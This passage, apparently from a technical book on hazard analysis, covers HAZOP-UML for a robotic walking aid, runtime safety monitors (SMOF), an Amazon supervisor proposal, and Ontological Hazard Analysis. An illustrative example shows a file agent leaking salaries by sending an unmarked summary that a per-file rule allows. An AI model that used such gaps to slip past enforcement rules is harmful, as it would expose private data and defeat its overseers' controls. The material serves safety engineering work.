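Guiochet describes a robot's intended behaviour with diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a graphical notation that software engineers often use early in a project. His running example is a robotic walking aid from the MIRAS project, designed for people in elderly care centres who have trouble walking and finding their way. The robot has a mobile base and a moving handlebar, and it helps patients stand up, walk and sit down. It also raises an alarm if it detects a physiological problem.

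Guiochet uses three kinds of diagram. A use case describes one task, such as standing up, and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows the messages the patient and the robot exchange during the task. A message can be physical, as when the patient starts the lifting movement by putting force on the handles. A state machine shows the robot's modes and the events that make it switch between them.

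The use case for standing up has nine conditions. For instance, before the task starts, the patient must be sitting, the robot must be in front of the patient, and the battery must have enough charge for the patient to stand up and sit down again. Six guidewords apply to conditions: "no", "other than", "as well as", "part of", "early" and "late". "No" means that the robot does not check the condition, which could then have any value. "Other than" means that the robot checks it and gets the wrong answer. Applying each guideword to each condition gives 9 × 6 = 54 possible deviations for this one task.

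Applying the guideword "No" to the battery condition gives the deviation "the charge is too low, but the robot starts the standing-up operation". If this happens, the robot stops moving while the patient is standing up or walking, and the patient loses balance or falls. Possible causes are a hardware or software failure or a mistake in the specification. The analyst recommends that engineers calculate the worst-case power consumption beforehand and that the robot use the lower bound of its charge estimate. The analyst also notes that if the robot stops during the standing-up movement, the patient will most probably fall back onto the seat. The analyst numbers the hazard, a fall due to imbalance caused by the robot, so that other rows can refer to it.

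With the guideword "other than", the same condition becomes a case where the robot has enough charge but reads it as too low. The robot does not start, which confuses the patient. The analyst rates the severity as "none" and makes no recommendation.

The recommendation in the first row translates easily into an entry in a permitted action set. If b is the lower bound of the estimated charge and E the worst-case consumption of standing up and sitting down again, the entry is

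"start standing up" is permitted ⇔ b ≥ E

The second row shows the drawback of this entry. The more cautious the two estimates are, the more often the robot refuses to help a patient it could have helped safely.

Guiochet distinguishes five attributes of messages, each with its own guidewords. The table gives one deviation for each attribute, with an example for the walking aid.

| Attribute | Guideword | Deviation | Example |
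|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Before | The message comes too early in the sequence | The patient puts weight on the handles before the robot is in position |
| Timing | Late | The message comes too late by the clock | The alarm goes out several minutes after a fall |
| Sender and receiver | No | The message never reaches its receiver | The robot raises an alarm, but no nurse receives it |
| Guard (a condition for sending the message) | Other than | The condition counts as true although it is false | The robot registers the end of the lifting movement while the patient is halfway up |
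| Arguments | More | A value is too high | The handlebar rises too far |

A message with a receiver and arguments is structured much like a tool call, so the same guidewords suit AI agents. In a state machine, the analyst applies guidewords to each transition, including its trigger, condition, action and destination mode. For example, applying "other than" to the destination gives the deviation in which a robot switches to the wrong mode.

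### Three projects and their hazards

Guiochet reports results for the walking aid and for two robots from the PHRIENDS and SAPHARI projects. Both are mobile robots with arms that work among people in factories. In the table, a deviation counts as interpreted if the analyst could give it a concrete meaning for that robot.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS (walking aid) | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 9 | 11 | 15 |
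| Conditions | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Condition deviations analysed | 297 | 317 | 324 |
| Condition deviations interpreted | 179 | 134 | 65 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Message deviations analysed | 1,397 | 676 | 2,196 |
| Message deviations interpreted | 589 | 163 | 87 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

For the walking aid, the analyst also examined 215 deviations of a state machine with nine modes and 19 transitions. Each project had one analyst, who drew the diagrams and worked through the deviations. A colleague then revised the tables, and robotics and domain experts validated the diagrams and results. Each study took at most half a person-month, so the number of combinations was manageable.

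The share of deviations that the analysts interpreted varied widely, from 45% in PHRIENDS to 30% for the walking aid's use cases and messages and 6% in SAPHARI, which nevertheless has the longest list of hazards. The robots, diagrams and analysts all differed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the variation was due to the analysts' judgment, although the guidewords clearly allow a lot of judgment.

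The results also depend on what the diagrams contain. In PHRIENDS, the analyst never used the guidewords for guards because none of the messages in the diagrams had a guard. If the robot sends a message only under some condition, and the diagram omits that condition, applying the guidewords will not reveal that the condition could fail. The door table had the same limitation, since it lacked the platform side.

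Before the HAZOP-UML study of the walking aid, a safety analyst and robotics experts held a workshop to list its hazards, a procedure known as preliminary hazard analysis. The workshop found six of the 16 hazards on the final list, and HAZOP-UML found all 16. The next table breaks down these results by the part of the model in which the hazards appeared.

| Source | Hazards found, out of 16 | Hazards that no other source found |
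|---|---|---|
| Preliminary analysis | 6 | None |
| Use-case conditions | 14 | The robot does not switch to safe mode when it detects a problem and keeps moving; the robot disturbs medical staff during an intervention |
| Messages | 13 | Sudden movements injure a patient whom the robot is carrying on its seat; frequent false alarms |
| State machine | 8 | None |

Conditions and messages thus complement each other. The state machine added no new hazards, but Guiochet values it for the additional causes and recommendations it produced. The obstruction of medical staff never came up in the workshop, but he considers it highly relevant in an emergency.

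The obstruction of medical staff appears in exactly one row of the HAZOP-UML tables, so misjudging that row would have left the hazard off the list. A fall caused by the robot appears in 98 rows and would stay on the list even if an analyst misjudged dozens of them. There may well be other hazards that a single row should have revealed but did not, and the comparison with the workshop cannot show those that both methods missed.

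Guiochet states that it is impossible to demonstrate formally that the guidewords suffice, and that no single technique finds every hazard. Based on his experience in the three projects, he still considers them sufficient to identify all the major hazards. This is a reasonable basis for using the method, but condition 1 requires that every relevant hazard be identified, and three projects cannot show that the guidewords achieve this.

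He also names two omissions in the method. It covers only hazards that arise from the robot's tasks, leaving electrocution, explosion and similar dangers to existing machine standards. It also leaves the environment out of both the diagrams and the tables. The same scenario could have different deviations and consequences in poor light, for example, but the analyst has no place to record this, so a permitted action set derived this way fails condition 2.

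### From hazards to invariants

A HAZOP-UML study ends with recommendations to designers. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014) uses such a study as the starting point for rules that a monitor enforces while the robot is running. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) presents the complete framework.

The monitor has its own sensors, computer and means of intervening. Machin and colleagues separate it from the main controller because an autonomous robot has software too complex to verify and surroundings too varied for tests to cover, whereas a small device that handles only safety is easier to check.

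Engineers first express each hazard as a safety invariant, a condition that is necessary and sufficient to avoid the hazard, such as "the speed stays below 3 m/s". Machin and colleagues assume that damage is immediate and irreversible once an invariant fails, so they call every state that violates one catastrophic. The monitor therefore has to act earlier, for example by braking when the speed reaches 2 m/s. It acts in warning states, which engineers choose so that the system cannot get from a safe state to a catastrophic one without passing through a warning state.

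The monitor can intervene through an inhibition, which prevents a change (for example, by locking the wheels of a stationary robot), or an action, which causes one (for example, by applying the emergency brake). Inhibitions correspond to an enforcement point's refusals, but a permitted action set has no equivalent of the monitor's actions.

The step from a hazard to an invariant is informal. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, notes that no method exists for this step and that it relies on the user's expertise. When the monitor cannot observe the hazard itself, engineers have to look for earlier events that lead to it and write invariants for those, though they may not be able to do so for every event. Machin and colleagues therefore claim only that formal methods ensure that the rules follow correctly from the invariants,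 provided that the invariants are valid.

### Speed with an extended arm

One of the robots that LAAS studied in the SAPHARI project has a mobile base and an arm that moves boxes between shelves and workstations. A sensor keeps the base away from obstacles, but it does not protect people from an arm that sticks out beyond the base. The invariant is that the arm must not extend beyond the base unless the robot is moving very slowly. If v is the speed and V₀ the limit, this becomes

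v < V₀ or the arm is above the base

Machin and colleagues divide speed into three ranges, using a margin m below the limit. The arm has two positions, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 states:

| Speed | Arm above the base | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below V₀ − m | Safe | Safe |
| From V₀ − m to V₀ | Warning: block the arm | Warning: brake |
| V₀ or more | Warning: block the arm | Catastrophic |

The entries after "warning" are the rules the method finds. In the model, speed can only move to an adjacent range, so there are three ways into the catastrophic state, one from each warning state. If the arm is out and the speed is in the margin, the robot could speed up, so the monitor brakes. If the robot is fast and the arm is in, the arm could extend, so the monitor blocks the arm. If the speed is in the margin and the arm is in, the speed could rise above the margin and the arm could extend in the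 same step. Machin and colleagues call this highly unlikely but possible, and blocking the arm in the margin prevents it.

The margin m has to be large enough for the brakes to work in time. If the robot's maximum acceleration is a, and t is the longest time between the speed entering the margin and the brakes taking effect, the speed can rise by up to a × t, so m must be at least a × t. With a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the margin must be at least 0.2 m/s.

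A program searches for the rules. Each warning state can receive either intervention, both or neither, so three warning states have at most 4³ = 64 possible strategies, as Machin and colleagues call a set of rules for one invariant. The program uses a model checker, software that examines every state a model can reach and tests whether a property holds there. Safety is the property

AG ¬catastrophic

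where AG means "in every state the system can reach". Safety alone would allow a strategy that keeps the brakes on permanently. Machin and colleagues therefore also demand permissiveness, the ability of the robot to go on doing its tasks. They approximate it by requiring, for every non-catastrophic state s,

AG EF s

where EF s means "there is a way to get to s". From wherever the robot is, it must be able to reach every state that is not catastrophic. This requirement plays the same role as Thomas's function FP in the door example, but engineers do not have to list the tasks. The program generates it from the states.

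To be permissive, the monitor needs to be able to block the arm as well as brake. Masson tried the same invariant with only the brakes. The monitor then has to brake whenever the speed enters the margin, whatever the arm's position, because it could not stop the arm from extending later. This strategy is safe but not permissive, because the robot can never reach V₀, even with its arm folded. With both interventions, the robot can fold its arm, accelerate, slow down and extend the arm again. The only loss, which Machin and colleagues accept, is that the robot cannot stay in the margin with its arm extended, because the monitor brakes there.

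The result can be restated as a permitted action set: the robot may extend its arm only at speeds below V₀ − m, and may accelerate to V₀ or beyond only while the arm is above the base. The brake is still necessary because a robot can gain speed without a command, for instance on a slope.

Machin and colleagues make no assumption about the main controller. Their model starts with every physically possible change, and the interventions only remove some of them. The result therefore holds whatever the controller does, even if its software is faulty or a learned model chooses the movement. The five non-catastrophic states serve as the set S that the train-door induction needed, and every command the monitor does not block counts as an outside event.

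### Invariants without an adequate rule

For other invariants, the search found no strategy that met both demands. The same robot carries boxes on its base and must stay below a speed V₁ while loaded, or the boxes could slide off. The monitor can detect a box and brake, but it cannot prevent a box from arriving. The only safe strategy keeps the robot below V₁ even when the base is empty. A box's arrival is an uncontrollable event in Ramadge and Wonham's sense, like the departure of a train with open doors.

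Machin and colleagues resolved this by assuming that only the robot's own arm puts boxes on the base. They also added the state of the gripper to the model and let the monitor prevent the gripper from opening or closing. The program then found 32 strategies. The permitted set became useful because the model excluded a hazardous sequence that can happen, in which a worker breaks the rules and puts a box on the base by hand. Machin and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer covers this case.

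Masson describes a similar problem with open-top boxes. The invariant was that the robot must not tilt a box it is holding beyond a certain angle, because parts could fall out. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not control the gripper, so it could not stop the robot from gripping a box when the gripper was already tilted. The team first weakened the invariant to cover only the area outside the storage zone, because the industrial partner considered a fall from a low height inside the zone less dangerous. LAAS later explored a version in which the monitor can also lock the gripper, and the program found a strategy for the original invariant.

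Adding an intervention costs money, because engineers have to build it and make it reliable. Weakening the invariant also makes the search succeed and costs nothing, but the proof then covers less. Someone who sees only the finished rules would not know that parts may still fall in the storage area.

Masson's case study was a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of airport runway lamps at night. According to Masson, the robot's hazard analysis led to 13 invariants, seven of which the monitor could handle. The HAZOP-UML analysis covered 1,623 deviations, interpreted 226 of them and identified ten serious hazards. Four of these were assigned to the monitor: excessive speed, entry into a prohibited zone, collisions, and a robot that nobody can remove from the runway. One hazard, debris on the runway, was left to mechanical design. The other five were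 addressed through operating rules for people, such as having the control tower confirm that no aircraft will use the runway.

Low battery charge was among the hazards left to operating rules, because the robot cannot measure its charge precisely. The same limitation led the team to drop a plan for the robot to drive itself off the runway if an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The plan would also have required reliable navigation, sensors and motors. Instead, an operator fetches the robot, so the monitor only has to make sure that the operator knows where it is. It does this by stopping the robot as soon as the robot loses communication.

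A correct rule can still leave the robot stranded, as happens with the prohibited zone. The analysis applied the guideword "other than" to loading a map and considered what happens if the operator loads the wrong one and the robot plans a route through a prohibited area. The analyst recommended physical markings so that the robot can detect the zone even with the wrong map. The monitor can only intervene with a full stop, after which the robot stands near the zone and cannot leave, since any movement might take it inside. This violates the requirement that every state remain reachable. Masson had to accept a weaker requirement, that every state be reachable from the starting state. A person has to move the robot before it can continue.

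The collision invariant was the hardest. To measure a lamp, the robot passes a sensor, mounted on an extension, 15 to 20 cm above it, so it has to come close to lamps while keeping away from people and vehicles. Its original laser sensors could not distinguish low obstacles from high ones, and a monitor that stopped for every obstacle would have made the measurement impossible. The team added a laser sensor on the extension to make this distinction, and an intervention that prevents the robot from turning towards the lamps. The monitor stops the robot for high obstacles and restricts its steering near low ones.

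This rule assumes that low obstacles do not move. A person who has fallen over might count as low, depending on how they lie. Masson mentions a related accident from 2016, in which a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley drove into a toddler who had fallen, because it could not detect him on the ground.

The collision model was also too large for the search. The program found a strategy for a simplified version with one obstacle and 16 warning states. A more realistic version with several obstacles had 94 warning states, which with two interventions allows up to 4⁹⁴, or about 4 × 10⁵⁶, combinations. A thorough search of this version did not finish in a realistic time, and a faster search that skips some options ended after four minutes without a result. Masson then wrote the rules by hand, following the simpler case, and model checking showed that they were safe and permissive.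 For large systems, it may therefore be more practical to propose a permitted set and check it than to compute one.

Each strategy covers one invariant, so rules for different invariants can conflict. Masson gives the example of a car that must brake when it gets too close to the vehicle in front and accelerate when the vehicle behind gets too close. Engineers merge the models and use the model checker to search for incompatible interventions. This check found none among the rules for the airport robot's four invariants.

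Many of the failures come from requiring permissiveness. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* calls the general version of this requirement very demanding, and in Masson's thesis, users can instead specify which states the robot needs for its work. For example, if the factory robot never has to drive fast, the strategy that uses only the brakes is good enough. This makes solutions easier to find, but engineers have to know in advance what the robot will need to do. They usually know this if the robot has a fixed job.

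### What the monitor can observe

Machin and colleagues assume that the monitor has no faults, that its sensors are perfect, and that its interventions always work when their preconditions hold. These assumptions correspond to condition 5. Machin and colleagues leave engineers to approximate them with redundant components and verification. They also restrict the method to invariants that compare observed quantities with fixed thresholds, which suits speeds, angles and distances.

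Many robots use machine learning to tell whether an object is a person. *Towards safety monitoring of ML-based perception tasks of autonomous systems* warns that a learned model can be wrong even when it reports 99% confidence. A correct rule such as "stop if a person is near" can still fail if its input is false. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for such models.

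### A supervisor proposed at Amazon

Amazon Robotics has proposed a monitor for robots that depend on learned perception. Gianpiero Negri, the company's head of robotics safety, presented the design at an STPA workshop at MIT in March 2026. The source is a company slide deck, *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), whose title slide describes the framework as a proposal in development.

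The robots carry goods through warehouses at up to 2 m/s among human workers. They detect people with a laser scanner, a depth camera and a neural network that combines the two. Negri applies STPA to a baseline design whose only response to danger is an emergency stop. Negri assumes this design also cannot detect inputs unlike those in its training data or a gradual decline in accuracy.

The analysis lists three losses, three hazards and nine UCAs. In one UCA, the robot starts moving again while a person is still 0.8 metres away, because the perception system's confidence has recovered. In another, the perception system reports a wrong classification with high confidence. Several of the scenarios that lead to these UCAs involve no broken part. For example, workers wear yellow vests that were not in the training data, or another robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds just as someone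 steps into the gap. In one scenario, the colour of the lighting shifts and accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without an alarm. Guiochet also used light as his example of a condition missing from his diagrams. Negri's analysis covers both lighting and how it can change after the robot enters service (condition 6).

Negri uses the UCAs to derive eight requirements and to add a runtime safety supervisor between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. One part of the supervisor checks for unfamiliar inputs, declining accuracy and failing sensors. Another predicts how risky the situation will soon become. The third chooses a response, which can be a lower speed, a different mode or a full stop.

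The requirements are looser than the constraints they should enforce. One system-level constraint limits the robot to 1.0 m/s within two metres of a person and 0.5 m/s within one metre. The slides assign the two UCAs that describe violations of this limit to a requirement that the robot slow down when it detects unfamiliar input, declining accuracy or a failing sensor. A robot with working sensors and a familiar view of a nearby worker meets none of these conditions, and none of the eight requirements repeats the speed limits. Inverting the UCA in which the robot starts moving too soon would give the rule "do not resume while a person is inside the safety perimeter", but the slides assign that UCA to a requirement that at least 95% of safety interventions be effective.

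A percentage like this cannot support the claim that no permitted sequence leads to a hazard. Another requirement is that the perception system detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, which allows up to 1,000 misses in which a rule that depends on detection would not apply. For a learned system, such targets are probably more realistic than perfect sensors, and they make the remaining risk visible. But they lead to an estimate of how often the robot will cause harm, not a proof like the one for the extended arm.

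Negri concludes in the slides that the architecture satisfies all eight requirements, crediting the baseline with two and the supervisor with the other six. This means that some component of the design addresses each requirement, not that measurements have shown the requirements are met. In March 2026, the STPA analysis, the architecture and the simulations were still in progress, and Amazon had yet to schedule a 30-day pilot with ten robots and a six-month field trial with 120.

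## Proving a hazard list complete for a fixed vocabulary

Guiochet thinks it is impossible to prove formally that the HAZOP guidewords suffice. Some safety engineers go further and claim that no hazard list can be complete. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, finds this claim odd. If he is right, analysts may be able to prove that condition 1 holds instead of relying on their experience.

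Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, calls the problem the "completeness question": have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? He thinks HAZOP is good at what it does but cannot answer this question. He summarized his own answer on a mailing list for safety engineers, in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* (2016). He proposed that analysts first state an objective criterion of completeness, then show that their list contains every hazard the criterion covers, and finally ask what the criterion does not cover.

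Ladkin judges whether a hazard list is complete against a vocabulary of all the objects in the system, their properties and the relations between them. A list that is complete for this vocabulary has relative completeness. For example, a vocabulary with only the terms "agent", "file", "private" and "sends" can express "the agent sends a private file", but not "the agent deletes a file".

Thomas's program also lists every combination of the terms it receives, but engineers have to supply the hazards. Ladkin wants to derive the hazards as well.

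### The steps of the method

Philosophers and computer scientists call such a list of objects, properties and relations an ontology, hence the name of Ladkin's method, Ontological Hazard Analysis (OHA). OHA combines HAZOP with formal refinement, a technique from computer science.

Ladkin's group used formal refinement in the 1990s to verify a mobile-phone protocol. They started with a description simple enough to be almost obviously correct, a queue that messages leave in the order they entered. They then added detail in small steps until they reached the actual protocol. Dirk Henkel proved, in about 100 pages, that each description was consistent with the one before it, so any doubt about completeness concerned only the first description.

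OHA applies the same idea to hazards:

1. Analysts choose a very small formal vocabulary.
2. They list every hazard expressible in it. Ladkin suggests doing this by applying the HAZOP guidewords to each term.
3. They analyse the causes of each hazard. Ladkin's test for a cause is counterfactual: A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A.
4. They add countermeasures, which remove the hazard, reduce its effects or make it less likely. They then repeat the causal analysis on the changed system to check that the countermeasures work.
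5. They refine the vocabulary by adding terms that describe the system in more detail. Definitions called meaning postulates link the old terms to the new ones. The analysts prove that the earlier safety requirements still hold and return to step 2.

Applying guidewords to a vocabulary is systematic, but it does not prove that the resulting hazard list is complete, because analysts can still misinterpret a combination. To prove completeness, they have to consider every statement the vocabulary allows. Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin (2009), in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, therefore set conditions for the first vocabulary. The number of statements that differ in meaning must be finite, and small enough for engineers to consider them all. Everyone involved must also be able to agree on which statements are safety requirements and see that these requirements are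 sufficient. Whether a vocabulary meets these last two conditions is a matter of judgment.

### A railway without signals

The most detailed application is Sieker's doctoral thesis, *Systemanforderungsanalyse von Bahnbetriebsverfahren mit Hilfe der Ontological Hazard Analysis* (2010), which examines a German railway procedure for single-track lines with little traffic and no signals. A dispatcher tells each driver, usually by radio, whether the train may go on to the next reporting point. The procedure's official rulebook is written in ordinary language.

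Sieker's first vocabulary, Level 0, has only two kinds of objects, trains and track sections. For a given section, he makes three statements about a train:

- in: the train is in the section.
- C: the train may occupy the section under central responsibility, which is the normal case.
- L: the train may occupy the section under local responsibility. This is for special trips on which the driver goes slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of track.

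Three statements that can be true or false give 2³ = 8 states. A requirement allows some of these states and rules out the others, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible requirements. Sieker does not have to judge all 256, because any requirement can be split into simple clauses of the form "if A and B, then C". Each of the three statements can appear in a clause as true, as false or not at all, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26 clauses after excluding the empty one.

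For two trains there are six statements and 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible requirements, but only 3⁶ − 1 = 728 clauses. Sieker goes through the clauses in order of length and keeps six as safety requirements.

| Requirement | In words |
|---|---|
| C₁ ⇒ ¬L₁ | A train with central permission for a section has no local permission for it |
| in₁ ∧ ¬L₁ ⇒ C₁ | A train that is in a section without local permission has central permission |
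| in₁ ∧ C₁ ⇒ ¬L₁ | A train that is in a section with central permission has no local permission |
| L₁ ⇒ ¬C₂ | If one train has local permission, no other train has central permission |
| in₁ ⇒ ¬C₂ | If one train is in the section, no other train has central permission for it |
| C₁ ⇒ ¬C₂ | If one train has central permission, no other train has it |

Together, these requirements imply that two trains can be in the same section only if both have local permission. The third and fifth requirements follow from the other four, but this redundancy does not make the list incomplete. Sieker argues that considering two trains is enough, because on a single track any dangerous interaction between several trains includes one between two.

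At Level 1, he divides sections into open track between two reporting points and tracks inside a station. At Level 2, he adds the driver's request, the dispatcher's clearance or refusal, and the statement "no obstacle is known". Two new requirements are enough to keep trains apart at this level:

- If a train has clearance and no obstacle is known, the section is actually free.
- If one train has clearance for a section, no other train has clearance for it in either direction.

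Sieker uses these requirements, the meaning postulates and a diagram of all the states of a journey to prove that the six requirements from Level 0 still hold. The proof covers only normal operation, because at this level he assumes that no train is travelling under local responsibility. It also needs a third requirement, that nothing happens except the changes of state shown in the diagram. Sieker lists this as a safety requirement because the analysis depends on it.

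The refinement exposed a gap in the rulebook, which does not cover an obstacle appearing in the section when a train with clearance is already on its way. Sieker therefore marks the resulting state "undefined" in his diagram. He could not have stated this problem at Level 0, because that vocabulary had no term for an obstacle.

Sieker also applied 11 guidewords to the nine relevant terms of Level 2. Of the 99 combinations, he marked 18 as deviations that the vocabulary could not express, and nine of these as hazardous. One was a train travelling through a section in the wrong direction. Analysts can use such results to identify which terms to add next.

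Level 3 adds messages, which can arrive garbled. If the dispatcher hears the wrong train number, for example, he believes a different train has asked for clearance. Sieker's solution is to have the driver ask again if no answer arrives within a time limit. Phil Thornley of SparkSure then wrote a program for the procedure in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs, and proofs link this code to the Level 3 description. According to Stuphorn and colleagues, the program's logic therefore adds no risk. The remaining risks come from the compiler, the hardware, the communications equipment and the people.

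Human error is a large exception, because Sieker assumes that dispatchers and drivers judge every message correctly and never break a rule. He notes, though, that misunderstandings have caused accidents despite the prescribed wording.

### An illustration with two files

The following small example uses the file agent to show how a complete hazard list can become incomplete. It is an illustration and does not come from the literature.

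The example has one agent, one file and one possible recipient. The vocabulary has four statements: "the agent reads the file", "the agent sends the file to the recipient", "the file is private" and "the recipient may see it". This gives 2⁴ = 16 states. The only hazard considered is H-1, private text in a place where someone without a right to read it can do so.

| Agent sends the file | File is private | Recipient may see it | Agent reads the file | States | Hazardous? |
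|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Any | 8 | No |
| Yes | No | Any | Any | 4 | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Any | 2 | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Any | 2 | Yes |

The two hazardous states differ only in whether the agent reads the file, since it can attach a file without opening it. A rule against sending after reading would therefore prevent only one of them. The table leads to a better rule:

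"send the file" is permitted ⇔ the file is not private or the recipient may see it

There are no other states, so the list of hazards is complete relative to the four statements.

Suppose the file contains salaries, and the agent saves a summary of it as a second file, which nobody marks as private. The agent then sends the summary to someone who is not allowed to see the salaries. This leaks the salaries, but the rule allows it because the agent has not sent the first file and the second is not marked as private.

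To express this leak, the analysts need a statement that relates the files, "the second file summarises the first". With four statements for each file, the vocabulary now has nine statements and 2⁹ = 512 states. If the analysts assume the worst case, in which every summary repeats private content, 132 of these states are hazardous. Applying the old rule to each file separately catches 120 of them and misses the 12 in which the agent sends the summary but not the original.

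Guidewords might have helped here. Applying "other than" to "the agent sends the file" suggests a case in which the agent sends a different file, which the first vocabulary cannot express. The analysts would then probably add a second file to the vocabulary. But if they did not also add the relation between the two files, their new list would be complete for eight statements and still omit the leak.

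### What the proof leaves open

An enumeration proves the hazard list complete relative to the vocabulary, but it has the same limits as Thomas's tables. Analysts can misjudge a state (condition 3), and the states omit anything the vocabulary leaves out. The proof therefore satisfies condition 1 only if the vocabulary covers everything relevant, which is nearly what condition 2 requires.

The textbook chapter *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* illustrates this with a pressure tank. The analysts take their first vocabulary from a diagram that shows the tank, its pipes and valves, and a sensor, but no rivets. A tank with a weak riveted joint could burst at a pressure that a sound tank would withstand, but the analysts cannot express this hazard until they add joints to the vocabulary.

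A defender of OHA could reply that the two-file example starts with the wrong vocabulary. Sieker began with a very abstract one, and the analysts of the file agent could do the same. Their first requirement could be "nobody learns private information without a right to it", which covers the summary and any other way of leaking the salaries.

However, an enforcement point cannot observe what someone learns, so the analysts have to refine the requirement until it refers to tool calls. For this they need a meaning postulate, such as "a person learns the contents of a file if and only if the agent sends that file to them". With this definition, they could prove that the rule for single files satisfies the abstract requirement. The summary would still leak, even with a complete list of hazards, because the definition is false.

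The railway analysis has a similar weak point. The proof at Level 2 relies on the requirement that a section is actually free if a train has clearance and no obstacle is known. No logical argument can guarantee this, because a tree may have fallen on the track without anyone noticing. Sieker explicitly lists as a hazard the case where the train has clearance and no obstacle is known, but the section is not free.

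This openness is probably the method's main practical advantage. Ladkin argues that informal notions leave many gaps in an analysis and make it impossible to survey them. OHA writes down every assumption behind the proof, so a reviewer can look at the definition of "learns" and ask whether it covers summaries. An ordinary worksheet might never state that assumption.

Proving completeness requires a tiny first vocabulary, because the nine statements about two files already give 3⁹ − 1 = 19,682 clauses. *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* says that analysts cannot enumerate every statement for every system and probably need a first level as simple as the one for the railway.

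### When to stop refining

Each refinement can reveal new hazards, so analysts need a reason to stop. Stuphorn and colleagues report figures that might seem to provide one. They applied OHA to a car's communications network, which can carry commands from the brake pedal to the brakes, for example. The first vocabulary had 14 terms. Combining these with 13 guidewords gave 182 deviations, 59 of them meaningful. The analysts then checked how many deviations they could express formally and added terms for the rest.

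| Version of the vocabulary | Terms | Share of deviations that were expressible |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 32% |
| Second | 39 | 84% |
| Third | 54 | 95% |

The share approaches 100%, but it is a share of only the deviations the analysts had already identified. A deviation nobody has thought of is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The figures therefore indicate that the vocabulary was catching up with the analysts' knowledge, but they do not measure how much of the real system it covered.

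Stuphorn and colleagues stop for practical reasons, when the description is detailed enough for programmers to write code from it or for engineers to apply standard risk analysis methods. This is a fairly natural place to stop for the inside of a program, because the code determines what the program does, apart from compiler or hardware faults. The program's surroundings have no equivalent level of detail. After adding summaries, the analysts of the file agent could add text that the agent types directly into a message, then recipients who forward messages, then colleagues who read over a recipient's shoulder. They can never conclude from the method that the next term will be irrelevant.

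Finding nothing new in two consecutive rounds is also not enough, because the terms added in those rounds may have been the wrong ones. Adding a second file without the relation "summarises" would be one example.

Ladkin reports that the computer scientist Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to show that the hazard analysis of an example in one of Leveson's books was incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied OHA to the same example and found features that Jackson had missed too. Ladkin presents this as a success for OHA, and it is some evidence that a formal vocabulary helps. But Jackson's analysis was also formal and still missed features, so the case gives no reason to assume that Sanders's analysis was complete.

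### Known and unknown uncertainty

In *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017) divide the gaps in analysts' knowledge into two kinds. Known uncertainties are gaps that analysts are aware of, such as not knowing whether a recipient's mailbox forwards messages automatically, while unknown uncertainties are gaps they haven't noticed. Leong and colleagues argue that existing hazard analysis methods tend to ignore the unknown kind, and that teams rarely keep good track of the known kind.

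In one example, operators at a safety meeting before a test flight ask whether a piece of equipment will work in a certain flight profile, but its specifications are missing. The project managers had known this since the design phase and had not followed up. A junior engineer worries that too many tasks will distract the pilot, but stays silent because he isn't sure this matters for safety.

Against OHA, the objection is that no formal criterion can cover unknown uncertainties. The analysts choose the vocabulary, so it can contain only what they already know about. A team that has proved its list complete may even stop looking for hazards sooner than one that has proved nothing. In the meeting, a vocabulary limited to equipment and flight profiles would have given a list that was complete for that vocabulary but omitted the distracted pilot.

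Leong and colleagues propose a checklist to widen the search. They reviewed the literature on more than 30 safety-related topics and sorted possible causes under six headings: human (which includes distraction), organisation, technology, process, information and environment. The checklist is meant to turn unknown uncertainties into known ones, which the team then records and tracks over the system's life. They state that they cannot claim the checklist is complete, and they warn against relying on it too heavily.

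The objection is correct, but it does not refute Ladkin, who claims only relative completeness. In his last step, analysts search for unknown uncertainties by asking what the criterion leaves out, and a checklist like this one could help them. The vocabulary also makes the search easier, because analysts can compare each checklist entry with a definite list of terms. For the file agent, the entry "communication" might prompt someone to ask what recipients do with a message. None of the nine statements refers to this. The analysts could then add forwarding to the vocabulary or record it as a known uncertainty. If they do neither, the permitted set still depends on the assumption that recipients do not pass on what they receive.

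## How many hazards analyses find and miss when compared

A vocabulary or checklist can guide analysts' search for hazards, but it doesn't measure how many they usually miss. One way to measure this is to have two teams analyse the same system, or to apply two methods to it, and compare the resulting lists. Each analysis missed any hazard that appears only on the other's list. Such comparisons can show that an analysis fails condition 1, which requires it to list every relevant hazard, but they can't show that it meets the condition.

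### Nuclear control systems

The comparisons often include two older methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts identify how each component of a system could fail and work out the effects. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as a release of radiation, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A combination that includes only the failures needed to cause the event is called a cut set.

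The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) compared FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and several other methods on a real reactor design. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, reports that only STPA found the scenario of an accident that had already happened at a plant of this design. The analysts did not know about the accident. But the review takes this result from an introductory guide to STPA, and a single accident is little evidence of how many other scenarios each method missed.

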